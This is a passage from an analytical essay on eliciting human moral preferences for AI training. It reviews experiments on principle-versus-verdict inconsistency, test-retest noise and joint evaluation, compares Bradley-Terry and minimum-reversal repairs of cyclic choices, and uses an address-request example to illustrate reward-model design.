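They do not claim that violations of the axioms are always mistakes, and later work supports their caution. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the original calculations. They also found that, taking all the axioms together, participants were more willing to change their choices for a real axiom than for its opposite. People who had selected a real axiom and then broken it changed their choices in 218 conflicts and dropped the axiom in 59. For the opposite rules, the figures were 25 and 44. This suggests that participants were not just obeying whatever rule appeared on the screen.

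When Bayle and colleagues analyzed each axiom separately, however, the difference remained for only two of the six, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Few people had selected the opposite rules, so there was little data for each axiom, and the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. But Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run a larger online experiment on the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery. In that experiment, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 percent of conflicts with it, and changed them to fit its opposite in 31 percent of conflicts with the opposite.

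Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people in the United States that tested only one axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It confirmed the original pattern, but with smaller effects. They suspect that people fail to recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. The contrast with moral principles is therefore most convincing for the simplest axioms, where people can easily see their mistakes.

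### Why do axioms survive when moral principles don't?

In both the income and gambling experiments, people endorsed a principle before they made their choices, the researchers used the opposite of each principle as a check, and nobody could amend anything. None of these shared features can by itself explain why the results differ. But the participants differed, and so did the stakes, because the gamblers were playing for their own money. Neither team tested both kinds of principle on the same people, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

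Andersson and colleagues point out that the axioms are compatible with one another, whereas principles of justice compete. A person can follow transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives at the same time, but often cannot maximize both the lowest income and the total. This explains well why fewer people subscribed to the principles of justice. It explains less about how people responded when confronted with a conflict, because each participant in the income experiment dealt with only one principle and its opposite. Competition could matter there only if the participant held a rival principle without having stated it, and that principle influenced the choice. I find that plausible, because someone who picks the program with the much larger total can see what she gained by breaking the Rawlsian principle, while someone who breaks transitivity usually can't point to a comparable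 gain.

This would also help explain why the efficient transfer principle did better. It only compares programs with the same total income, so following it never means accepting a lower total. The Rawlsian and leaky-bucket principles can both require that, and the utilitarian principle can require leaving the poorest with less.

Abstract wording may be another cause. A rule about whether moving money around could turn one list of incomes into another does not bring a particular society to mind. People may have subscribed to a formula and understood it only when they saw it applied. The popularity of the opposite of the Gini principle suggests this, as do the 653 people who subscribed to both a principle and its opposite.

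Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2024) planned a second experiment to examine this possibility. Their registration, *Eliciting preferences over distributive justice principles*, reports that people vary in how well they can apply the same five principles to particular incomes. They planned to have 600 people work through ten pairs of income distributions and then rank the principles. Some would practice applying the principles, some would also learn whether their answers were correct, and a comparison group would apply an irrelevant rule. If practice alone changes the rankings, some people who seemed to give up a principle were understanding it for the first time. The registry entry contains no results.

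Wording can't fully explain which principles people keep, though. The efficient transfer principle involves a chain of hypothetical reallocations and is harder to follow than "the lowest income is larger", yet people kept it much more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck's axioms were very abstract, and people mostly kept those too.

The last explanation is that people never meant their principles to hold without exception. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, distinguish universal statements from generics. The universal statement "all ducks lay eggs" is false because male ducks don't, but the generic "ducks lay eggs" is still true. A generic can be true even when most members of the group are exceptions. For example, "snakes are venomous" is true, although only about 15 percent of snake species are. Lerner and Leslie think that "lying is wrong" often works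 the same way. If so, someone can believe it and still approve of lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, because that exception doesn't make the principle false.

Confusion starts when people agree to the universal version of a statement because the generic version is true. Leslie and Gelman showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of eight invented animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. The children said yes 51 percent of the time when asked whether all gorps have curly hair, even though they could see the exceptions. They said yes only 21 percent of the time when asked whether all *these* gorps have curly hair, so they understood the word "all". Lerner and Leslie argue that adults make the same error with moral principles.

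The evidence for that last step is less direct. Adults in the gorp study did not make the error, and Lerner and Leslie rely partly on a theory that people think in generics by default and need effort to suppress this. Their explanation fits the income experiment, where subscribing turned a principle that people may have held loosely into a rule without exceptions. It also fits the gambling results if people think that transitivity has few legitimate exceptions, although the experimenters did not ask them. But people who hold a principle as a generic see no contradiction, so we might expect them to leave both answers standing, and in the income experiment participants often didn't. This could be because subscribing ruled out exceptions, so participants who wanted one had to unsubscribe.

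Lerner and Leslie use the point to argue that people are often right to give up the principle. If a universal principle seems true only because a generic one is, people have no reason to trust it over a firm verdict about a case. Peter Singer, whom they quote, took the opposite side in 1974. He suggested that our verdicts about cases may come from discarded religious systems, distorted views of sex, or customs that once helped a group survive, and that it might be best to start again from nearly self-evident principles. If Singer is right about a given topic, people in an experiment who keep their verdicts and drop their principles are keeping a prejudice.

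The respondent in the address case said "never", but she may have meant it as a generic statement that allows exceptions, the way people mean "lying is wrong". Her verdict would then contradict the sentence the researcher wrote down, but not what she meant. If the researcher makes her choose between the two, she will probably drop the sentence, and the researcher will record that she has no objection to an assistant that withholds relevant information. Before confronting her, the researcher could ask whether she means always, usually, or only when nothing more important is at stake.

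## Does pointing out an inconsistency do more than a second look?

People also contradict themselves between two cases without having stated any principle. Suppose a respondent refuses to give a man his ex-wife's address, and a few questions later lets a woman have her ex-husband's. If the callers differ only in sex, and the respondent doesn't think sex matters here, one of her answers should change. If she changes one after a researcher points this out, the inconsistency may not be the reason, since she might have changed it anyway if he had simply asked her again.

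### Three ways of asking again

*Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports an experiment that helps separate these possibilities. In it, 1,313 online participants judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and then judged them all again. One group saw the cases again one by one. Another judged the two cases of each pair side by side on one screen, a method called joint evaluation. The last group also judged them side by side, but first reviewed their own earlier answers and said whether these were consistent. This prompt is milder than a confrontation, because the researchers asked whether the answers conflicted without asserting that they did.

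Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 6. The inconsistency score is the gap between the two answers in each pair, added up over the five pairs, so it runs from 0 to 25. Here is how it works for one invented respondent:

| Pair | First answers | Gap | Second answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 2 | 6 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
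| 4 | 4 and 4 | 0 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Score | | 6 | | 4 |

Her score falls by a third, although she left one inconsistency alone and created a new one.

In the first round, participants answered 62 percent of the pairs inconsistently. The second round went as follows:

| | Separately again | Side by side | Side by side after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
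| Average score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction in score | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs whose gap shrank | 56% | 68% | 66% |
| Inconsistent pairs whose gap closed | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Inconsistent pairs whose gap grew | 7% | 7% | 5% |

A second look at the separate cases reduced inconsistency by 23 percent. Putting the cases side by side added a statistically significant 15 percentage points to that reduction (p < 0.001). The prompt added another 10 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

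Other results also give little evidence that the prompt helped. It did not raise the share of inconsistent pairs that participants improved or fully resolved. The 10-point difference also depends partly on the averaging method. The reported reductions seem to be averages of each person's percentage reduction, so someone whose score rises from 1 to 3 counts as minus 200 percent and can cancel out several people who improved. If we compare the group averages instead, the scores fell by 28, 42 and 46 percent, and the prompt adds only about 5 points. Still, the experiment doesn't show that the prompt is useless. If individual reductions vary as much with the prompt as without it, a simple comparison of averages would need about 560 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 10-point effect. These groups had fewer than 440.

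Participants who acknowledged an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it. But some acknowledged one and left it in place, and others became more consistent without acknowledging any. Those who acknowledged an inconsistency may also have been more careful people who would have improved without being asked.

### How much improvement would chance produce?

Across all three groups, the gap shrank in 63 percent of the initially inconsistent pairs. To see how impressive that is, imagine that everyone answers by rolling a die in both rounds. A first gap of 1 can shrink only if the next two dice match, which happens in 6 of 36 rolls. A first gap of 5 shrinks in 34 of 36. Averaged over all the gaps that dice produce, the probability that a gap shrinks is

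(10·6 + 8·16 + 6·24 + 4·30 + 2·34) / (30·36) = 520/1080 ≈ 48%.

In each product, the first number counts the rolls that give a first gap of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the second counts the rolls that give a smaller gap next time. So rolling dice would narrow the gap in nearly half of the inconsistent pairs. But it would also widen the gap in 31 percent of them, while participants widened it in only 7 percent, so they were clearly not answering at random.

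A more realistic respondent regards the two cases as exactly alike but answers a little unsteadily. Suppose her considered answer isn't at either end of the scale, and she gives it half the time, with a quarter of her answers one point too high and a quarter one point too low. She will answer 62.5 percent of pairs inconsistently, about the same share as the real participants. In the second round, without any reflection, she will narrow the gap in 47.5 percent of those pairs (including 37.5 percent where she closes it) and widen it in 10 percent. In the group that saw the cases separately, 56 percent of gaps narrowed, including 38 percent that closed, and 7 percent widened. Much of what looks like self-correction in that group could therefore come from people who had no real contradiction to correct.

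This happens because the calculation follows only the pairs that started out inconsistent and leaves out the consistent pairs that later become inconsistent. When all the pairs are counted, the expected score is the same in both rounds, at 3.75 for the unsteady respondent and about 9.7 for the dice. The experiment's score counts all the pairs, and in the separate group it fell from 5.11 to 3.68, which a constant amount of noise cannot explain. These participants must have answered more steadily the second time, thought harder, or remembered the matching case.

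We can't tell from the experiment which. But the participants who judged the cases side by side had the same opportunities to settle down, think and remember, so we can subtract these effects by comparing the two groups. If we compared the side-by-side group only with its own first answers, we would credit joint evaluation with the whole 38 percent, even though about three fifths of that occurred without it.

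### Joint evaluation can change the verdict

Seeing two cases together can also affect which answer people choose. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, gave 300 people online one of three variants of the train emergencies that Lombrozo used. In one version, a boxcar will kill three workers unless the participant diverts it toward a single worker, and 75.5 percent said they would. In another, it will kill five unless the participant drops a large man in front of it through a trapdoor, and only 41 percent said they would. When both emergencies happened at once and there was time to flip only one switch, 45 percent chose to drop the man, 18 percent chose to divert the boxcar and 37 percent did nothing.

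Much of this apparent reversal can be explained without anyone changing their mind. Suppose everyone who is willing to drop the man is also willing to divert the boxcar. Then 41 percent accept both actions, and when they can do only one, they have good reason to save five people rather than three. We would then expect 34.5 percent to divert the boxcar and 24.5 percent to do nothing. The actual share who diverted it was 16 points lower, and most of that difference was added to the share who did nothing.

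A later experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it asked how moral each action was. People who considered only one emergency rated diverting the boxcar at 6.0 out of 10 and dropping the man at 5.0. People who compared the two directly rated dropping the man as slightly more moral. These results show a difference between groups, since each condition had different people, but Landy, Lemli and colleagues report in *Moral preference reversals* that such reversals also occur within the same people.

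Barak-Corren and colleagues attribute the shift to differences in how easily people can put principles into words. "Save the most lives" supports dropping the man, and "do no harm" supports leaving both switches alone. Diverting the boxcar but refusing to drop the man requires a subtler principle, that one may cause harm as a side effect but not as a means. Many people seem to judge by this principle, but few can state it. People may also just find it unpersuasive once they see that following it lets more people die. If the first explanation is right, joint evaluation favors principles that are easy to state, and a designer who uses it to remove inconsistencies may also remove some sound distinctions.

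The order of the cases also affects people's judgments. Several studies found that people judge diverting a train less permissible if they have just considered pushing a man in front of it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that such effects also occur in professional philosophers. The order of the cases even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they found that the effects remained when participants had to pause and consider other versions of the case.

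Order effects are a problem for any measure of consistency, because matching answers can depend on which case came first. Someone who refuses to push the man and then refuses to divert the train has given matching answers, but might have approved of diverting if that case had come first. In the address example, a respondent who hears from the male caller first might refuse both callers, while one who hears from the female caller first might help both, and both respondents would get a perfect score for consistency.

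### Do people need someone else to spot the conflict?

The prompt in *Fallible but improvable* relied on participants to judge their own consistency, and people are not very good at this. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people, reported in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* In both, participants were more likely to recognize an inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own.

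The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. If people overlook their own inconsistencies because they want to look good to themselves, having to account for their judgments should help, but it made no difference. Participants spent longer checking other people's answers than their own, but this explained only a small part of the gap. Luptakova and colleagues also found no support for the idea that other people's answers look more inconsistent because we don't know the reasons behind them. However, they used low confidence as the sign of limited insight, and someone who doesn't know another person's reasons can still be very confident.

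If outsiders are better at seeing real conflicts, a researcher or program that points them out could achieve more than asking people to check their own answers. But if some of the conflicts outsiders see aren't real, the researcher or program will also wrongly accuse more people of inconsistency. For example, the respondent may have treated the callers differently because she thinks men are more likely to use an address to hurt an ex-partner. That may be a bad reason for a policy, but it would mean she didn't regard the two cases as equivalent.

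### Judgments that change on their own

Psychologists have also asked people the same moral questions days apart, without pointing out any inconsistencies in between. In one study, 288 people, nearly all British, considered six dilemmas and rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. When they rated the same dilemmas again about a week later, on average 49 percent of ratings had changed and 14 percent had crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

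Reflection seems to account for little of this. When 241 of these people returned for a third round, those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, which is not what we would expect if they had found a good reason and stuck to it. Only 16 percent of participants said they had changed their minds about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these participants made fewer than a fifth of the changes. People don't always remember why they changed their minds, so 16 percent may be too low.

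Changes of this size can be mistaken for the effect of pointing out an inconsistency. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents give contradictory answers about the two callers, and each answer has a 14 percent chance of flipping when the question is asked again, independently of the other answer. A contradictory pair becomes consistent if exactly one answer flips, which has a probability of 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24 percent. About 10 of the 40 would therefore resolve their contradiction by chance. About 14 of the other 60 would become inconsistent if asked again, but a researcher who confronts and re-asks only the 40 would miss them.

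People's answers are similarly unstable when they are asked repeatedly who should receive a kidney, a setting closer to AI training. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave small groups of participants the same choices in ten sessions and found that answers were less stable when the decision was harder. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between hypothetical patients who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient had several features in their favor. The true rates may be higher,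 since about two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

Some of these participants seemed to simplify how they decided over time, considering fewer features of the patients. Others varied with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow changes that come from genuine reconsideration and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but that the two often can't be told apart from a record of choices alone. Statistical methods can correct for noisy answers, but they don't show why a person's choices changed.

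### What to measure before crediting confrontation

To measure what confrontation adds, a study needs two comparison groups, with respondents assigned at random. One group answers the same cases again, separately and after the same delay as the confronted group, with no mention of a conflict. The other sees the cases side by side without comment, because a confrontation normally puts both answers in view, and this alone had a clear effect in *Fallible but improvable*. Only the confronted group's change beyond that of the side-by-side group is due to pointing out the conflict.

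Respondents whose answers were consistent at first must also answer again, so the researcher can count new contradictions as well as those that disappear. The researcher should also randomize the order of the cases. If respondents refuse both callers in one order and help both in the other, the procedure has made their answers consistent without revealing what they think about giving out addresses.

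The researcher also has to record which answer changed and in which direction. The inconsistency score is the same whether the respondent now refuses both callers or helps both, but models trained on those two sets of answers would behave in opposite ways. Finally, the respondent should be able to say how the cases differ. Otherwise, a respondent who keeps both answers for a good reason looks the same in the data as one who hasn't noticed the conflict.

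## Should the respondent or the analyst repair inconsistent answers?

A researcher who finds an inconsistency can ask the respondent to resolve it or resolve it himself. Asking takes time and may push her toward the answer she thinks he wants. Resolving it himself requires an assumption about why she contradicted herself, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption, even with only three answers.

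Suppose the man who asks for his ex-partner's address could get one of three replies:

- A refuses in one line and gives no reason.
- B pretends there is no address on file and explains how to contact her through a court.
- C admits that the assistant has the address, refuses to share it, and offers to pass on a message.

The respondent sees the replies two at a time. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits all three answers. She may have clicked the wrong button once. But she may also have ranked the replies on three separate grounds and chosen whichever was better on two of them:

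| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Helpfulness | B | C | A |
| Honesty | C | A | B |

Suppose a respondent always chooses the option that does better on most of three values. A beats B on safety and honesty, B beats C on safety and helpfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness and honesty. Her choices form a cycle, but she made no mistake because she followed the same rule every time.

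### Four ways to repair the cycle

The researcher could discard the respondent, on the assumption that people who contradict themselves weren't paying attention. But a single cycle is weak evidence of inattention. Someone who flips a coin for each pair would be kept three quarters of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Someone with a firm ranking who gets each answer wrong with probability q would be discarded with probability q(1 − q), or 9 percent if q is 10 percent. Discarding respondents also removes people who are torn between safety and honesty, which makes the question look easier than it is.

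Another repair is to give each reply a score and treat the answers as noisy signs of the differences between scores. The standard version is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the replies have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B).

The analyst picks the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. For the cycle, that probability is

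σ(s_A − s_B) · σ(s_B − s_C) · σ(s_C − s_A).

The three differences always add up to zero, so changing the scores to fit one answer better makes the fit to another worse. The product is highest when all three scores are equal. The model then predicts a 50 percent chance for every pair, which treats the respondent as indifferent among the three replies. This repair assumes that each reply has a fixed value for her and that she errs more often when two values are close.

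Minimum-reversal ranking instead selects the order that contradicts the fewest answers. The order A-B-C contradicts only her preference for C over A, but B-C-A and C-A-B also contradict one answer each, so three rankings tie, each with a different winner. The method assumes that she has a true ranking and that every answer has the same chance q of being wrong, however close the options are. If the true ranking contradicts k of her n answers, the probability of her giving all n answers is q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k), which is highest when k is lowest, as long as q is below one half.

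The two methods can disagree even when there is plenty of data. Suppose the respondent judges each pair ten times over several weeks. She picks A over B nine times, B over C seven times, and C over A six times. The order A, B, C contradicts 10 of her 30 answers, fewer than any other order, so minimum reversal selects it. Bradley-Terry selects A, C, B, which contradicts 14. When every pair comes up equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their total wins, and C has nine (six of them against A) while B has eight. The fitted probability that she prefers B to C is 47 percent, although she chose B seven times out of ten.

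The researcher could also show the respondent her three answers and ask for a ranking, but let her decline to give one. She might say that she misclicked, or that honesty matters most to her, which would give the ranking C, A, B. This is the only repair that can distinguish a slip from a real conflict, but it assumes that her answer after seeing the conflict is closer to her views than her earlier ones.

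### What AI developers do with noisy answers

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, and those who do have already chosen a way to repair inconsistent answers. They may never see a cycle, because an annotator can't produce one by comparing a single pair of replies to a prompt or by ranking several replies at once.

Cycles can still arise when analysts combine answers from different people. Suppose one annotator cares only about safety, another only about helpfulness, and a third only about honesty. Each ranks replies A, B and C consistently, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Bradley-Terry again gives all three replies equal scores, so the scores don't show whether three people disagreed or one person answered inconsistently.

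Equal scores also don't mean that the finished model will use the three replies equally often. Developers keep the language model close to its starting version, so if training works exactly as intended, replies with equal scores keep their original relative frequencies. If the starting model gave reply C three times as often as reply A, the finished model will too, and the respondent's conflict gets settled by how the model behaved before anyone asked her.

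A developer can correct for noise by assuming that a share q of the recorded choices is simply wrong, however clear the comparison was. The formula becomes

P(the record shows A preferred to B) = (1 − q) · σ(s_A − s_B) + q · σ(s_B − s_A).

This probability never falls below q, so a few stray answers affect the scores less. But someone has to choose q. If q is 6 percent, the lowest rate of unusual answers in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, equal scores still fit the respondent's cycle best. If q is 20 percent, the highest rate, a firm ranking with one wrong answer fits slightly better (a probability of 0.128, versus 0.125 for equal scores), and the same three rankings still tie. Whether the analyst records her as indifferent or as having firm views but making a mistake therefore depends on the assumed error rate.

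### Correcting for known biases

These methods treat errors as random. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a repair for errors that lean in a particular direction. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates this repair with the case of a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments don't fit expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider this theory the right standard for such decisions. They would rather clear up the inconsistencies in an interview, and offer their correction for cases where that is impossible.

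A typical survey question describes an operation that will either cure a condition or kill the patient. The patient says what chance of success, p, would make the operation as attractive as living with the condition. If full health is worth 1 and death is worth 0, expected utility theory implies that life with the condition is worth p. A patient who answers 90 percent seems to value life with the condition at 0.9.

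However, people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose the patient sees a cure as a gain and death as a loss, compared with living with the condition, and weighs losses λ times as heavily. If life with the condition is worth U, his answer means that

p(1 − U) = λ(1 − p)U, and therefore U = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

With λ = 2.25, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The full method also corrects for how people overweight or underweight probabilities. In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the full method removed the discrepancies between two survey methods that should have given the same values. That is encouraging, although it doesn't show that the values are correct.

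A developer could treat annotators the same way. If annotators generally overrate long replies, the developer could lower the scores they give to those replies. But the annotator in the "flurk" example said she chose the longer reply for its tone, and the correction would still discount her choice as if length had influenced it.

### Is there a consistent chooser to find?

Infante and colleagues object that corrections of this kind assume an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. The analyst claims to recover this agent's preferences by removing the distortions the shell causes, which economists call preference purification.

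An inconsistency alone isn't enough to tell which answer is distorted. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who had received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from these figures whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

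Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's tastes but with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But these facts may not determine which option is better overall, and if they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. In that case, removing all of Joe's limitations would not reveal a stable preference, because he doesn't have one.

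They also doubt that the correction for probabilities removes an error of reasoning. The correction treats the patient as if he had misjudged the chances, but the survey told him what they were. If someone asked him a moment later how likely the 1 percent outcome was, he would presumably say 1 percent.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defense of purification Infante and colleagues criticize, denies that it requires a hidden person. He describes purified preferences as an account of what matters most to a real individual, one "which the agent can affirm or dispute" (quoted in Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*). This is a good answer if the individual sees the account. It is a weaker answer for a correction designed for unconscious patients, or for annotators whom nobody contacts again.

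Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality is about reasoning well, and structural rationality is about having attitudes that fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without an inner agent. An analyst could then hold the respondent to a standard of coherence without assuming that a flawless reasoner inside her already meets it. But coherence alone doesn't determine her ranking. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A, and C-A-B are all coherent, and each overrules exactly one of her answers.

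Infante and colleagues do not object to analysts who adjust inconsistent answers without claiming to have found the respondent's true preferences. A doctor, for example, may need consistent numbers to reach a decision, and can adjust a patient's answers to fit the model. They call this regularization, and compare it to assigning one home address to people who have two or none. A developer who trains a reward model could also describe the adjustments as regularization, since the model has to give every reply a score. That would be more honest than calling the scores "what people prefer", but the developer would lose most of the authority they hoped to get from asking people.

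Letting respondents revise their own answers doesn't require assuming a hidden chooser either, although the result may depend on how they go about it. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, once broke his own axioms. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that, in each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. He asked himself whether, on the other 11 tickets, he would give up $500,000 for 10-to-1 odds in favor of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this,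 but they see no reason to think that Savage's line of thought led to the one correct answer.

### Respondents who review their own answers

Health economists already include a review step in routine surveys. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes health in five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, each with five levels of severity, which makes 3,125 possible health states. To value these states, researchers ask members of the public to imagine living in one for a fixed period and say how many years of life they would give up to avoid it. A respondent might give up three years to avoid moderate pain but only two to avoid severe pain, with everything else the same.

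In *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, respondents valued ten states and then reviewed their answers in a feedback module. They could flag any state they felt should be reconsidered but could not give it a new value. A survey protocol for Romania, *Measuring health-related quality of life in the general population and Roma communities*, also puts a feedback module after the valuation tasks.

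When a respondent flags an answer, she says that she no longer trusts it, and the analyst decides what to do about it. In the A-B-C cycle, a flag may be enough, because if the respondent flags her preference for C over A, her other two answers imply the ranking A, B, C. She also has less reason to guess what the researcher wants to hear, because nobody asks her for a new answer. But in the health survey, the analyst learns from a flag on severe pain only that two years was wrong, not what the right number would be.

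Benjamin and colleagues let people go further. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 returned two to four weeks later to do it again. The students saw the same gambles presented in different ways. For example, one might appear as two 50 percent chances in a row and again as a single 25 percent chance. Expected utility theory requires the same choice for both versions.

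When a student had chosen differently, the computer displayed both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify the difference. Students who said no could change either choice, or change their minds and keep or swap both. If their choices formed a cycle, they could rank the options or tick a box saying they did not want to. The program repeated the whole process once in each session.

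Benjamin and colleagues also asked students about some of their consistent pairs of choices, to check whether being asked was enough to make students change their answers. Students who attended both sessions revised inconsistent pairs to make them consistent 46 percent of the time, but changed consistent pairs only 1.9 percent of the time. This rules out random changes in response to prompting, but not demand effects, because a student who thinks the researchers want consistency would also leave a consistent pair alone.

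Students showed 22.4 percent of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4 percent at the end of the second session. For cycles, the share fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. Discarding everyone who had a cycle at the start would therefore have excluded at least 38 percent of the students. One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently at a later stage of an investment depending on whether they had just turned down a safe alternative. They did so in 13.9 percent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end, so these choices may express something they really care about, such as how the result will compare with what they passed up.

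### Did the answers get better, or only more consistent?

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that random error in the students' choices fell by about 70 percent. Their statistical model counts every departure from a standard form of expected utility theory as error, so measured error would also fall if students had merely learned what consistent answers look like.

A better test is whether students arrived at the same choices in both sessions, because people who remove inconsistencies without getting closer to their own views could do so differently each time. Their first choices matched across sessions 68.1 percent of the time, and their revised choices 72.2 percent. The improvement is statistically significant but modest next to the fall in inconsistency. The study also had no comparison group that answered again without seeing any conflicts, so some of the improvement may come from taking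 a second look. Benjamin and colleagues report that in an experiment by Breig and Feldman, people who were simply allowed to revise earlier gambling choices raised their average score on a consistency index from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect.

The students' explanations suggest that not all their inconsistencies were noise. They attributed 46 percent of their revisions to a mistake in the original choice, but for another 38 percent they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both explanations as support for the axioms, because they think deliberation helped the students understand their preferences. But in the second group, the earlier answer may have correctly reported what the student wanted at the time. If so, an analyst who corrected it before the student deliberated would have been trying to recover a preference the student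 did not yet have.

### Choosing a repair

Analyst repair takes far less time and money. In Benjamin and colleagues' study, the first session's questionnaire took returning students about 64 minutes on average, and students earned $40.25 per session. The researchers think the procedure is too long and complicated to use directly in financial advice. But much of the questionnaire time went on training, psychological tests and the original choices, so an elicitation project that only returned to a few conflicts would be quicker and cheaper.

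Demand effects are a more serious problem for respondent revision, and careful wording removes only part of it. Benjamin and colleagues regret telling students that they chose one option in one question "but" another in a second, since "but" implies a mistake, and they suggest "and" instead. The reasons researchers present also matter. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's gamblers endorsed the axioms so readily partly because they saw simple rules without any reasons to break them. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments on both sides in 1974, participants found the case against one of these axioms more compelling, even in a problem where most of them had obeyed it.

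Analyst repair avoids these pressures, and anyone with the data and code can reproduce it. A fitted reward model doesn't list the people whose choices its scores contradict, but the developer could identify them by checking the scores against the recorded choices. With respondent revision, the researcher can keep the original answer, the new one and the reason for the change. The record of the original has to be accurate, since people often fail to notice when a researcher shows them an answer they never gave.

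Analyst repair also makes it hard to preserve ambivalence. Benjamin and colleagues' students left 160 of 591 cycles unranked. In only 15 percent of these refusals did they say the options were equally good, while in 46 percent they said they didn't know which they preferred. Assigning the options equal Bradley-Terry scores would treat every refusal as indifference. A researcher can distinguish indifference from ambivalence by slightly improving one option. Correcting a typo in reply A should be enough to make a respondent choose it over reply C if she is indifferent between them, but not if she is torn between safety and honesty.

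A developer with limited time could use the analyst's methods to choose which conflicts to take back to the respondent. With the 30 answers above, minimum reversal and Bradley-Terry both rank A first, so the developer doesn't need to ask her anything more if the only aim is to find the best reply. The two methods differ on whether B or C comes second. If the training data will include that pair, the developer should ask her whether she would rather have the assistant lie about the address or admit to having it.

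## How do values cards and moral graphs work?

In Moral Graph Elicitation, the respondent describes what she pays attention to when deciding whether the assistant should lie about the address or admit to having it, rather than just giving a verdict. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose interviewing many people this way and combining the results into an "alignment target", a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. The three work at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organization, and OpenAI supported the project.

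Klingefjord and colleagues think that many people who disagree about the right answer care about compatible things, and that rules and slogans hide this. If so, a developer who collects neither principles nor verdicts can avoid many conflicts between them.

### From a rule to a values card

The procedure starts with a user's message that people would answer differently. Participants in the trial picked one of three messages, in which a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used.

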